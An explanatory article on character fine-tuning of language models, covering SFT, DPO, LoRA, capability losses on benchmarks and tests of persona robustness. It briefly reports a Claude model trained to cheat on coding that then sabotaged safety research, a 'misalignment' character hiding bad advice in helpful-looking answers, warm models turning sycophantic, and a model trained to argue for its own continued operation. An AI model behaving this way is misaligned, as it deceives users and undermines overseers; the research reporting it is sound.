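# Keeping a language model's general abilities while fine-tuning it into a character

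## Character fine-tuning and the abilities it can disturb

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its character, or persona, is the stable traits, values and manner that its text shows by default. A user can get a sarcastic reply from a chatbot by asking for one, but character fine-tuning, also known as character training, can make thechatbot sarcastic without being asked. It does this by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anthropic wrote in *Claude’s Character* (2024) that it began character training with its Claude 3 models, and that the traits it wanted were curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Its later *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that the company now trains towards.

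Character training changes the same weights that produce the model's arithmetic, recall of facts and code, so it can lower scores on all of these. Methods that protect the scores can weaken the character. Nobody knows very well how bad this trade-off is. Lambert writes in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models, that the core trade-offs of character training remain unknown as of 2026.

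### How fine-tuning instils a character

Character fine-tuning usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, which can already follow requests and hold a conversation. We call this the original model, and the fine-tuned version the character-trained model.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) give answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, before and after they trained it into a "nonchalant" character with DPO and then SFT (both explained below). In one prompt, the user asks whether it is normal to call the police about a neighbour's dog that won't stop barking. The original model listed six considerations, including local noise ordinances, animal control, a polite word with the neighbour and a written record of dates and times. The character-trained model wrote one paragraph that opened with "Oh man, neighborhood dogs can get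 pretty chatty sometimes!", suggested a chat through the fence and closed with "Just roll with it!"

The new answer about the dog leaves out the ordinances, animal control and the written record. The model probably hasn't lost the ability to include them, since the researchers wanted an assistant that keeps advice simple. But the omissions show how hard it can be to separate manner from content, even in a single answer.

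**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it adjusts the weights $\Phi$ to raise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\Phi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each token given everything before it. "Oh man" counts for as much, token for token, as the advice that follows. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, built such a dataset from 3,667 pairs of messages between people and chatbots. They turned every chatbot reply into a warmer version meant to keep the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the result.

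**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** works from pairs of answers. In character training the preferred answer $y_w$ is typically in character and the rejected answer $y_l$ is not. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

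Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was when DPO began, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. $s(y)$ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of an answer. Lowering the loss makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

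**KL divergence**, which underlies that restraint, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two models' output distributions is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose the original model starts 90% of its answers with "While" and 10% with "Oh", and character training reverses the proportions. The divergence of the new first-word distribution from the old one is about 1.76 in natural-log units, even though the model's abilities haven't changed. A KL penalty, which is a training term that punishes distance from the original model, therefore discourages the intended changes in character as well as damage to abilities.

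**LoRA adapters** limit how fine-tuning can change the weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition $BA$, giving $W_0+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension $r$ is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 64, the rank Maiya and colleagues used, the addition has about 524,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Subtracting $BA$ recovers the original model exactly. But while the adapter is in place, it affects every prompt, including mathematics. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their open-weight models with LoRA, and the smallest of them still lost 8.6 points on a test of broad knowledge.

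### Why training the manner can disturb the ability

A language model generates every token with the same weight matrices, and none of them are reserved for tone, so an update that makes a joke more likely also changes how the model processes a proof.

A little calculus makes this more exact. Let $L_{\text{char}}$ be the model's loss on the character data and $L_{\text{gen}}$ its loss on general problems. One small training step of size $\eta$ on the character data changes the general loss by roughly

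$$\Delta L_{\text{gen}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{gen}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{char}}.$$

Each step towards the character hardly changes general ability if the two gradients (the directions in which each loss rises fastest) are at right angles, but makes the model a little worse at everything else if they point in opposing directions. Training on character data alone includes no check for which case holds. The accumulated harm is called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through training on new data. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting after all kinds of fine-tuning, notes that most earlier work looked mainly at factual knowledge and left behaviour in conversation largely unexplored.

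Manner and ability seem to overlap inside the network, but not completely. Lambert describes research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations. Researchers find one by averaging the activations over responses that show a trait and subtracting the average over responses that suppress it. Adding the vector to the activations while the model generates text strengthens the trait. Other researchers have isolated a persona by deleting up to 60% of the connections in each layer and keeping those that matter most to it. These results indicate that traits have some structure of their own. But Lambert warns that such heavy pruning could harm fluency, recall or reasoning in ways that coarse benchmarks miss, a risk that would not exist if traits and abilities were cleanly separated.

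The choice of which layers to fine-tune may also matter. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning only a model's later layers let it learn unsafe behaviour in one domain with less spread to others. They measured the spread of behaviour, not benchmark scores, so this is only a hint about where to train.

Scores can also fall because the character itself answers worse, even if the model has forgotten nothing. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that training on vast amounts of text teaches a model to simulate many sorts of people, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, it would be natural for scores to depend on the character. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research, which makes sense if the training had picked out the sort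 of person who cheats. Anthropic is confident that the theory explains part of how assistants behave but unsure how much it leaves out.

If it is right, a timid character should give timid answers regardless of what knowledge its weights still hold. Maiya and colleagues trained one persona to be "remorseful". When asked for five historical dinner guests partway through its training, this model apologized for its limited knowledge of history but still named Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie, Albert Einstein, William Shakespeare and Frida Kahlo.

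Better evidence comes from a control experiment in the journal version of the warmth study. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report that warmth training raised error rates on four sets of factual and medical questions by an average of 7.43 percentage points. They then fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, but with cold, concise replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The researchers concede that the warm and cold data may differ in more than warmth, but fine-tuning in itself is very unlikely to have caused the increase in errors.

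The content of the training answers also affects how well a model keeps its general abilities. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on data written in a malicious character left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on data full of incorrect advice lowered them across subjects.

### Measuring ability

Capability retention is the character-trained model's benchmark score minus the original model's score on the same test, given in points with a standard error. Six benchmarks recur in this field, and they differ in how much the model must write before answering.

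| Benchmark | What it tests | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge in 57 subjects, from school to professional level | Not needed |
| ARC | Multiple-choice school science (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) | Not needed |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words, with a single number as the answer | Several steps |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | A long chain |
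| IFEval | Obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format | Not needed |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Tool use: choosing the right software function and filling in its arguments | Little for single calls; some tasks run over several turns |

The last column matters more than it might seem to, because small losses in accuracy compound over many steps. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 99% of the time, and fine-tuning lowers that to 98%. Its accuracy on one-step questions falls by only one percentage point, but its chance of getting every step of a 50-step solution right falls from 61% to 36%. A character that prefers short, breezy replies may also write out less of its working, which is another reason to test long problems separately.

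On MMLU and ARC, the model often doesn't write anything. The evaluator compares the probabilities it assigns to the listed options and takes the highest as its answer. Maiya and colleagues scored all five of their benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, this way. Their finding that most characters reduce ability only slightly therefore doesn't extend to long written reasoning, and they call the evaluation an initial one.

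On MMLU, the original Llama in that study scored 67.4 ± 3.3 (standard error), and the version with a "loving" character scored 65.3 ± 3.4, a drop of 2.1 points. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7, and the result would be consistent with either no loss or a loss of ten points.

Because both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can usually work better than comparing average scores. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts an item as forgotten if the model got it right before a training stage and wrong afterwards, and as a gain if the reverse happened. If 60 answers in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right, the score falls by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point. The count also shows that 60 items were forgotten, while the average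 shows only a net loss of 20.

### Measuring character

Persona strength needs a trait score, $T$, and researchers build it in different ways. Ibrahim and colleagues used a warmth score that rises when a passage of text looks more likely to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". Maiya and colleagues had models choose between pairs of traits to adopt, and ranked the traits from the choices as one would rank chess players from their games. Whatever the score, the shift in it becomes easier to read as a share of the shift that training produces with no protection:

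$$P=\frac{T_{\text{method}}-T_{\text{original}}}{T_{\text{unprotected}}-T_{\text{original}}}$$

$P$ is 0 when the model is back where it started and 1 when the method kept the whole shift.

An invented example shows why retention alone can mislead. None of these figures comes from an experiment.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | Trait score $T$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Unprotected character training | 70 | 70 | 1 |
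| Method A | 80 | 13 | 0.05 |
| Method B | 77 | 58 | 0.80 |

Unprotected training lowered the mathematics score by ten points. Method A restored all ten, but its $P$ is (13 − 10)/(70 − 10) = 0.05, so it kept almost none of the character. It restored the points by undoing the training, and the developer could have had much the same result by not training the model at all. Benchmark scores alone would not reveal this failure. Method B lost three points but kept four-fifths of the character, which most developers would surely prefer.

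$P$ is unstable when unprotected training hardly changes the trait, because the denominator is then close to zero. Its values are not strictly comparable between studies that use different trait scores. A $P$ of 1 is not always the best result, since unprotected training may overshoot into caricature, and a method with a $P$ of 0.8 could then produce the better character. A trait score from ordinary prompts also doesn't measure whether the character survives a user's attempts to break it, which requires separate tests.

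### Families of protection

Replay mixes general-purpose examples, such as mathematics problems and everyday instructions, into the character data, so each update includes the gradient of the loss on general examples. Distillation through the model's own outputs trains on text generated by the model, an earlier copy of it or a differently prompted copy. Such text is expected to require smaller changes to the weights than text from other sources. Weight interpolation and merging combine the original and trained weights after training, in the simplest case as $\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha(\theta_{\text{trained}}-\theta_{\text{original}})$, where the bracketed difference is the task vector and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to keep.

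## What a character costs without protective measures

Protective methods are only worth using if character training does real damage to a model's general abilities. Published measurements of this damage differ, partly because researchers have tested different kinds of ability. Maiya and colleagues give the fullest open account. They ran benchmarks before and after training, and released their code, data and models.

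### The Open Character Training recipe

Three small instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) were each trained into eleven characters, including "loving", "sarcastic" and "impulsive".

Each character begins as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's list includes a statement that it finds thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics. The researchers revised the wording after seeing how early models turned out.

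A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then serves as the teacher. It receives the constitution as a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and answers a set of prompts in character. The student, the model being trained, answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. DPO then uses the teacher's answer as the preferred one and the student's as the rejected one. Some of the prompts come from LIMA, a general collection of questions and instructions. The researchers designed new ones to bring out particular statements in the constitution.

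Different models wrote the two answers in each pair, so the answers differ in more than character, and DPO also pushes the student towards GLM's general habits of phrasing and layout. The researchers added a KL penalty on each token to keep training stable. They also added an SFT term on the preferred answers, with a weight of 0.1.

In the last stage, the student generated its own training data. It answered ten prompts about itself a thousand times each and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. One prompt was for a long Wikipedia-style biography, in which the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers ran one pass of SFT over these 12,000 transcripts. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 64 in both the DPO and SFT stages, then merged them.

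This baseline is partly protected, because the KL penalty, the adapters and the self-written text probably all keep the student near its starting point. Cruder training could well reduce general abilities more.

### What the capability scores show

Maiya and colleagues benchmarked three of the eleven characters. "Flourishing" is candid and puts the good of humanity first, "loving" is gentle and supportive, and "misalignment" is a saboteur that hides bad advice in answers that look helpful. They used MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA (resistance to common misconceptions), WinoGrande (working out which of two things an ambiguous sentence refers to) and HellaSwag (picking the most likely continuation of a short scene). The table gives the change in score from the original model, in percentage points.

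| Model | Character | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| | Loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| | Misalignment | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| | Loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| | Misalignment | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
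| Gemma 3 4B | Flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| | Loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| | Misalignment | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

The two benevolent characters, flourishing and loving, also caused notable losses, although Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misalignment character did. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing character and to 47.4 with the loving one. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.7, and even the smaller fall is four times that. Llama scored lower on all five tests with both characters. Most of those ten drops could individually be noise, but noise alone would be unlikely to lower all ten scores.

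Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 64.1 with the flourishing character. As with the loving character, the reported standard errors are more than 3 points, which would allow for no real loss. But those errors look too large. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives a 67% score a sampling error of 0.4 points. The same calculation reproduces the reported errors for ARC and HellaSwag. Calculating the error separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and averaging the results would give about 3.3 points. If the evaluation software did that, the 3.3-point loss is almost six standard errors of the difference between the scores, too large to be noise.

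Some of the gains are also puzzling. Qwen's WinoGrande score rose by 10.7 points with the flourishing character and by 7.7 with the saboteur. It's hard to believe that either character taught Qwen to resolve ambiguous sentences. More likely, the original model did badly because the test was scored by probabilities, and almost any fine-tuning would have shifted those probabilities. This might also explain some of the fall on TruthfulQA. Such scores can apparently move by ten points with little change in what the model can do.

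The researchers give no scores for the impulsive character, which jumps to conclusions, or for the remorseful one, though these two seem more likely than most to answer badly. None of the five tests required written reasoning.

### Training on another model's answers

The clearest evidence of damage to written reasoning comes from 2026 experiments unrelated to character. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune various student models on another model's answers to ordinary chat requests. They gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests: IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad mathematics. Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held. On MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, some students did much worse and others only slightly worse. Scores fell more on the harder MATH-500 problems. A score near 50% on 200 problems has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the smaller drops could be due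 to chance.

The training data contained almost no mathematics, and removing the few easy sums made no difference, so something about copying another model's chat was making the student models worse at mathematics. This matters for character training because developers often have another model write the in-character answers. Maiya and colleagues did this with GLM, and their five benchmarks were of the kind least likely to reveal the damage.

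The researchers tested four explanations.

Qwen models lost ability even when they learned from stronger teachers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so imitating a weaker model can't explain all the losses. When the researchers plotted the losses against the gap in ability between teacher and student, the fitted line predicted a substantial loss even with no gap. Weaker teachers did tend to do more harm, though much of that pattern came from the Llama models, which were both poor at mathematics and harmful to learn from.

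Perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text, only weakly predicted the damage from fine-tuning. High-perplexity text might do more damage because the student has to change its weights more to reproduce it. But the researchers also fine-tuned students on lists of three-digit numbers generated by the teacher, and these did much less harm than the chat answers despite having higher perplexity.

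Fine-tuning might damage the weights at random, as adding noise to them would. To test this, the researchers trained a student on an equal mix of its own answers, labeled mode A in the system prompt, and the teacher's answers, labeled mode B. When they tested the student under each label, its scores were worse only in mode B. Random damage would have shown up in both modes, since both use the same weights. So the student could still reason normally, but had also learned a second, worse way of working that the mode B label switched on.

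The researchers favour the explanation that fine-tuning pushed Qwen into an unfamiliar reasoning style. Qwen models set out their working with mathematical notation and formatted headings, often even in chat. They stopped doing so after training on answers from Llama 8B, which seldom writes that way in chat. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had taught Qwen to solve problems in its own style, and that it had no practice at solving them in Llama's. This would explain why lists of numbers did so little harm, because they contain no reasoning style to copy.

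Several other results fit the idea of a borrowed style. A damaged Qwen model's scores recovered quickly when the researchers began its solution with some text from the original Qwen. They also put examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training, so that the student would tie the new style to the prompt, and removed them for the test. This helped a large Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, but helped Llama 70B and a small Qwen model less. The researchers call each piece of evidence weak and rely on the combination.

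Their strongest evidence that the ability survived is that a little further training usually restored most of the lost performance. This training again used general chat requests, with answers that the same students had written before the damage. A few chat answers can't teach olympiad mathematics, so the ability must still have been there. However, allowing up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed the gap between a damaged Qwen model and the original but didn't close it. When the researchers repeated the work while training all the weights, the Qwen students recovered fully but Llama 70B did not. Llama 70B had also got worse in both modes of the labelling test, so it may have some deeper damage.

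An ability that a model retains but doesn't use is no help to users. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a nine-billion-weight model that was trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions. After further fine-tuning on bare answers, its median response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for a model without the repeated training. Forcing it to begin reasoning didn't fix this, but a few training updates on correct worked solutions did. The researchers call the reasoning "suppressed", but add that it is gone in practice for anyone who fine-tunes such a model and stops there. The same would apply to a developer who releases a character-trained model without a repair step.

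Models that write out private reasoning before they reply may also lose that ability, since character data often consists only of finished replies. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that Qwen3 14B, after fine-tuning on chemistry answers without reasoning, quickly stopped producing valid reasoning, even while its chemistry scores rose. In the experiments on other models' answers, however, two Qwen3 models trained with reasoning switched off kept their ability when reasoning was switched back on. The amount or type of training may explain the difference, but a developer can't assume that reasoning will survive just because the training data contains none.

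The harm extends to training for traits. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model to give weight to animal suffering or to argue for its own continued operation. Its scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell more when GPT-4.1 had rewritten the training answers than when the model had rewritten them itself. Rewrites by the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered scores, which is more evidence against the explanation that a weak teacher causes the loss. The model's own rewrites did less harm but also produced weaker traits. De la Fuente and Conmy also found a GPQA loss in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on Claude-written answers expressing a philosophy of impermanence. Other researchers had trained that model and hadn't reported any capability tests.

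### When written mathematics survives

Training for a role doesn't always harm written reasoning. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoleCDE*, built almost 24,000 dilemmas in which a role's interests conflict with ordinary ethics. In one, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that would delay an urgent shipment. Models usually took the ethical option, even when told to play the role. The researchers then fine-tuned two models to decide more often as the role would, using either SFT on answers that followed the role's interests or DPO that preferred those answers to the ethical ones. The roles still came from the prompt, so this isn't strictly character training, but it trains a model to act on a character's values.

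Both methods made role-consistent decisions more common in all eight categories of role. The changes in ability, in percentage points, were small:

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT | +0.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| | DPO | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT | −0.1 | +0.6 | −2.5 |
| | DPO | −1.0 | +2.7 | −3.3 |

The GSM8K results are the most useful here, because the test needs several steps of written working. Neither model lost more than a point on it. Sampling error alone could explain the largest loss, Llama's 3.3 points on GPQA. The scores match a version of the test with 448 questions, so the loss amounts to 15 questions, and the model started only about five points above guessing. The researchers give no error bars. Llama scored 34.2% on MMLU before training, about half of what Maiya and colleagues measured for the closely related Llama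 3.1. The test was probably reading its answers incorrectly, and its later gain of 2.7 points may only reflect a change of format.

The two models seem to have generated their own training answers. If so, their good GSM8K scores fit the explanation that copying another model's reasoning style causes the damage. But GSM8K is also much easier than MATH-500 or olympiad problems, and in the experiments that trained on other models' answers, performance fell most on hard problems.

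### Losses that come from the character itself

A model fine-tuned into a character can perform worse because it has lost an ability, or because it gives wrong answers that suit the character when it could answer correctly. Extra mathematics in the training data may help a model that no longer reasons properly, but it would do little for one that answers wrongly to stay in character.

The misalignment character is the obvious case, because its constitution calls for advice that looks helpful but may mislead, and many of its training answers to LIMA questions were subtly wrong. Qwen's MMLU score dropped by only 0.6 points while its TruthfulQA score dropped by 19.1, so it evidently kept most of its knowledge. Llama's 13.5-point drop on MMLU is harder to interpret, because a model gets the same score whether it has forgotten the right option or learned to prefer a wrong one. Asking the model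 to answer as an honest expert could separate these two explanations, since a recovery in its score would show that the knowledge had survived.

Training a model to be friendly can also lower its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, probably because it reflects the harder conditions, in which users express feelings or false beliefs. The overall average of 7.43 points is a better guide to plain questions.

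MMLU and GSM8K scores hardly changed in four of the five models. The fifth, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU and none on GSM8K, the reverse of the pattern in the experiments on other models' answers. Its loss may therefore be real forgetting in a small model. Warmth training probably didn't erase medical facts and trivia from the other four, since their scores were stable across MMLU's 57 subjects.

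The pattern of errors also suggests that the warm character caused them. When users expressed sadness along with a question, the gap in error rates between warm and original models widened from 7.43 points to 11.9. When users stated a false belief along with the question, warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. A question requires the same knowledge whether or not the user is sad, so warm models seem to have become less willing to contradict people, especially unhappy people.

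Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies had slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points. They also used a system prompt to ask three of the original models to be warm, without fine-tuning. Errors still tended to rise, though by less and not as consistently. The largest drops in performance came when users stated false beliefs, up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so forgetting can't explain those losses.

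Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison with cold training also helps to rule out the foreign style of the training data as the cause. The original conversations came from ChatGPT, so for the Llama and Qwen models both the warm and the cold replies derived from another model's writing, but only training on the warm ones consistently did harm. The comparison is less clean for GPT-4o, because the researchers trained its cold version at a lower learning rate (the size of each training step) to keep training stable. For Llama 70B and Qwen 32B they used identical settings and still found the contrast. In the preprint, which compared only those two models, they reported significant differences in around 90% of test conditions. In the journal version, which added GPT-4o and used a looser significance threshold, the figure was 79%. The results still support warmth as the cause, but slightly less consistently.

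Another way to rule out forgetting is to alter a model's personality while it runs, without changing its weights. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that are more active in text showing a trait than in text showing its opposite. They then raised or suppressed the activity of those neurons while the model answered questions. This produced ten personas, one high and one low for each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

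All ten personas lowered scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, in all four models tested. The low-extraversion persona lowered them most, by an average of 39.5 points. Yet every persona raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. The models' weights did not change, so forgetting cannot explain the losses on BIG-Bench Hard.

If high and low extraversion both damage reasoning, some of that loss must come from altering neurons at all, rather than from the personality. Comparing the high and low versions of a trait partly controls for this. High openness beat low openness by an average of 11.2 points across models and tests, and high extraversion beat low by 10.4, while high neuroticism scored 1.9 points below low. These gaps suggest that the choice of trait matters, but they could be partly artefacts, because the method raises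 different neurons for the high and low versions, and one set may be more important for reasoning in general. Within the Qwen family, the effects on reasoning were also largest at seven billion weights and close to noise at 14 billion. Warmth training is better evidence that a character can make a model less accurate, because it has a matched control and raised errors in every model tested, including GPT-4o.

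### How far LoRA explains the small losses

LoRA may have limited the loss of general abilities in these studies, a possibility Maiya and colleagues raise. Training all the weights might do more harm.

Other kinds of fine-tuning offer some support for this. Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, summarize earlier findings that LoRA often learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less, and that its rank controls the trade-off. They also cite work in which well-tuned LoRA with enough capacity matched full fine-tuning, so LoRA doesn't always have this effect. In their own experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to classify financial headlines, and its scores on GPQA, IFEval and a harder version of MMLU stayed close to the original model's. But they searched over many training settings and kept only the runs that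 beat the original on every test. Five runs passed, four of them with the same low learning rate. This is good evidence that LoRA can preserve general abilities, but because the runs were selected for doing so, it is much weaker evidence that LoRA usually does.

They also measured how much scores vary between runs of the same model. Qwen3 8B without fine-tuning scored 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5% in three runs of a 198-question version of GPQA. With that much variation, a loss of two or three points in a single run is very hard to interpret.

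LoRA doesn't prevent serious damage. The students that lost so much on MATH-500 after copying another model's answers had trained with LoRA, and training all the weights gave a broadly similar pattern. A lower rank doesn't guarantee a smaller loss either. Ibrahim and colleagues used rank-8 adapters, with an eighth as many trainable parameters per matrix as those of Maiya and colleagues. Both groups started from the same Llama 3.1 8B, but the lower-rank warm version lost more on MMLU than the flourishing and loving versions did. The training methods and data also differed, so this comparison can't show that the lower rank caused the larger loss. GPT-4o, which OpenAI's service fine-tunes in full, kept its MMLU and GSM8K scores after warmth training, though it's also a far larger model than the others, which may have protected it.

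Learning rate could matter as much as the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general ability in specialized fine-tuning, with similar performance on the target task. When training a character, however, a lower rate might preserve scores only because it trains the character weakly. Measuring LoRA's contribution would require training the same character on the same data with and without it, tuning the learning rate for each, stopping both at equal persona strength, and comparing them on long written mathematics.

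## Testing how firmly a character holds

Comparing training methods at equal persona strength requires measuring that strength in more than ordinary chat. A character holds if it persists in situations unlike the training data. A sarcastic model may drop its sarcasm when a user asks for a neutral tone, when its earlier replies were plain, or when it writes an email for an office task. A method that protects general abilities could weaken the character outside ordinary chat without changing the chat score.

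### Asking the model about itself

The easiest test to run is a personality questionnaire, in which the model rates statements about itself. Maiya and colleagues cite research in which models' self-reports only weakly matched people's impressions of them, and other work in which a persona prompt changed a model's self-reports more than its behaviour. Questionnaires are especially doubtful for models trained with Maiya and colleagues' method, because most of the transcripts in its last stage are answers to questions about the model's own character. A questionnaire would partly test whether the model can repeat its training data.

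Maiya and colleagues therefore had models choose between traits. A system prompt named two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a real user's question, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had picked. The researchers used 25,000 such judgments to rank the traits. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, it was 0.87, so the three models had come to prefer similar traits. The test also distinguished between similar characters. The flourishing character leaned more towards ethics and away from sycophancy, and the loving one was gentler.

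This test still asks the model to adopt a trait, which is different from showing one by default. GLM also wrote the preferred answers for DPO, so it may favour loving answers that resemble the ones it wrote. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges could make the results circular and recommend checks with human raters and other judges.

### Judging free text

Judging ordinary answers comes closer to what users see. In *EigenBench* (2025), models judge one another. A judge reads two answers to the same scenario, comments on how well each fits a constitution, and picks a winner. The judge doesn't know which models wrote the answers, and those models never see the constitution. Verdicts from models that score well count for more. The researchers used this method to test the loving version of Llama alongside the original Llama, a Llama prompted with the same constitution,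 and three other models, and concluded that the character training had worked.

A judge can also check whether the character has turned into a caricature. Maiya and colleagues compared their trained models with steered ones, whose activations they pushed towards the character during generation. One steered Llama replied to a question about vaccines in capital letters and then ran dozens of words together with hyphens. The answer was sarcastic but hardly usable, and a trait score without a coherence check could still rank the steered model higher. GLM, the judge, rated the trained model's answers more coherent than the steered model's in 78% of comparisons for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma.

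### Instructions to drop the role

Maiya and colleagues tested whether users could get the models to break character. They took 500 prompts from PURE-DOVE, a conversation dataset they hadn't used in training. Each model answered every prompt once as written, then eight more times with a different instruction added each time, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only."

To score the answers, they fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small text classifier, to identify which of the 11 characters each answer best matched. For each of the three models, they trained one classifier on the normal answers and applied it to the answers given under the eight instructions. They report F1, which combines how often the classifier is right when it names a character with the share of that character's answers it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.09.

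Characters created by a system prompt broke easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma, but poorly on Qwen. The full training recipe scored highest on average across models, ahead of its DPO stage alone.

F1 measures how easily the classifier can tell the characters apart, which may take only a faint trace of each character. This is a weakness when comparing protective methods, because a method could halve the number of jokes in every answer without lowering F1, as long as the remaining jokes were enough to identify the humorous model. The classifier also has no "neutral" option, so it must assign even a completely bland answer to one of the 11 characters.

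The right response also differs across the eight instructions. A character-trained model can reasonably stay in character when told "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." But "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style" is a reasonable request, and a model that ignores it has become worse at following instructions. An average over all eight counts staying in character as a success in both cases. Developers would do better to score the instructions separately and decide for which ones the model should stay in character.

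A system prompt that describes a different character is a harder test. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous draft, reports an experiment that combined three versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned, with prompts for the same three characters. EigenBench scored the nine combinations. Training accounted for 95% of the variation in how loving the answers were, and the prompt for 5%. For misalignment, training accounted for 43%, and the loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour. These percentages leave out any interaction between training and prompt. The researchers suggest that Qwen's earlier training to be helpful and harmless explains the difference. If so, characters that resemble the original model will be easier to preserve than those that oppose it, and a method tested only on a kind character may look better than it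 is.

### A neutral first turn and long conversations

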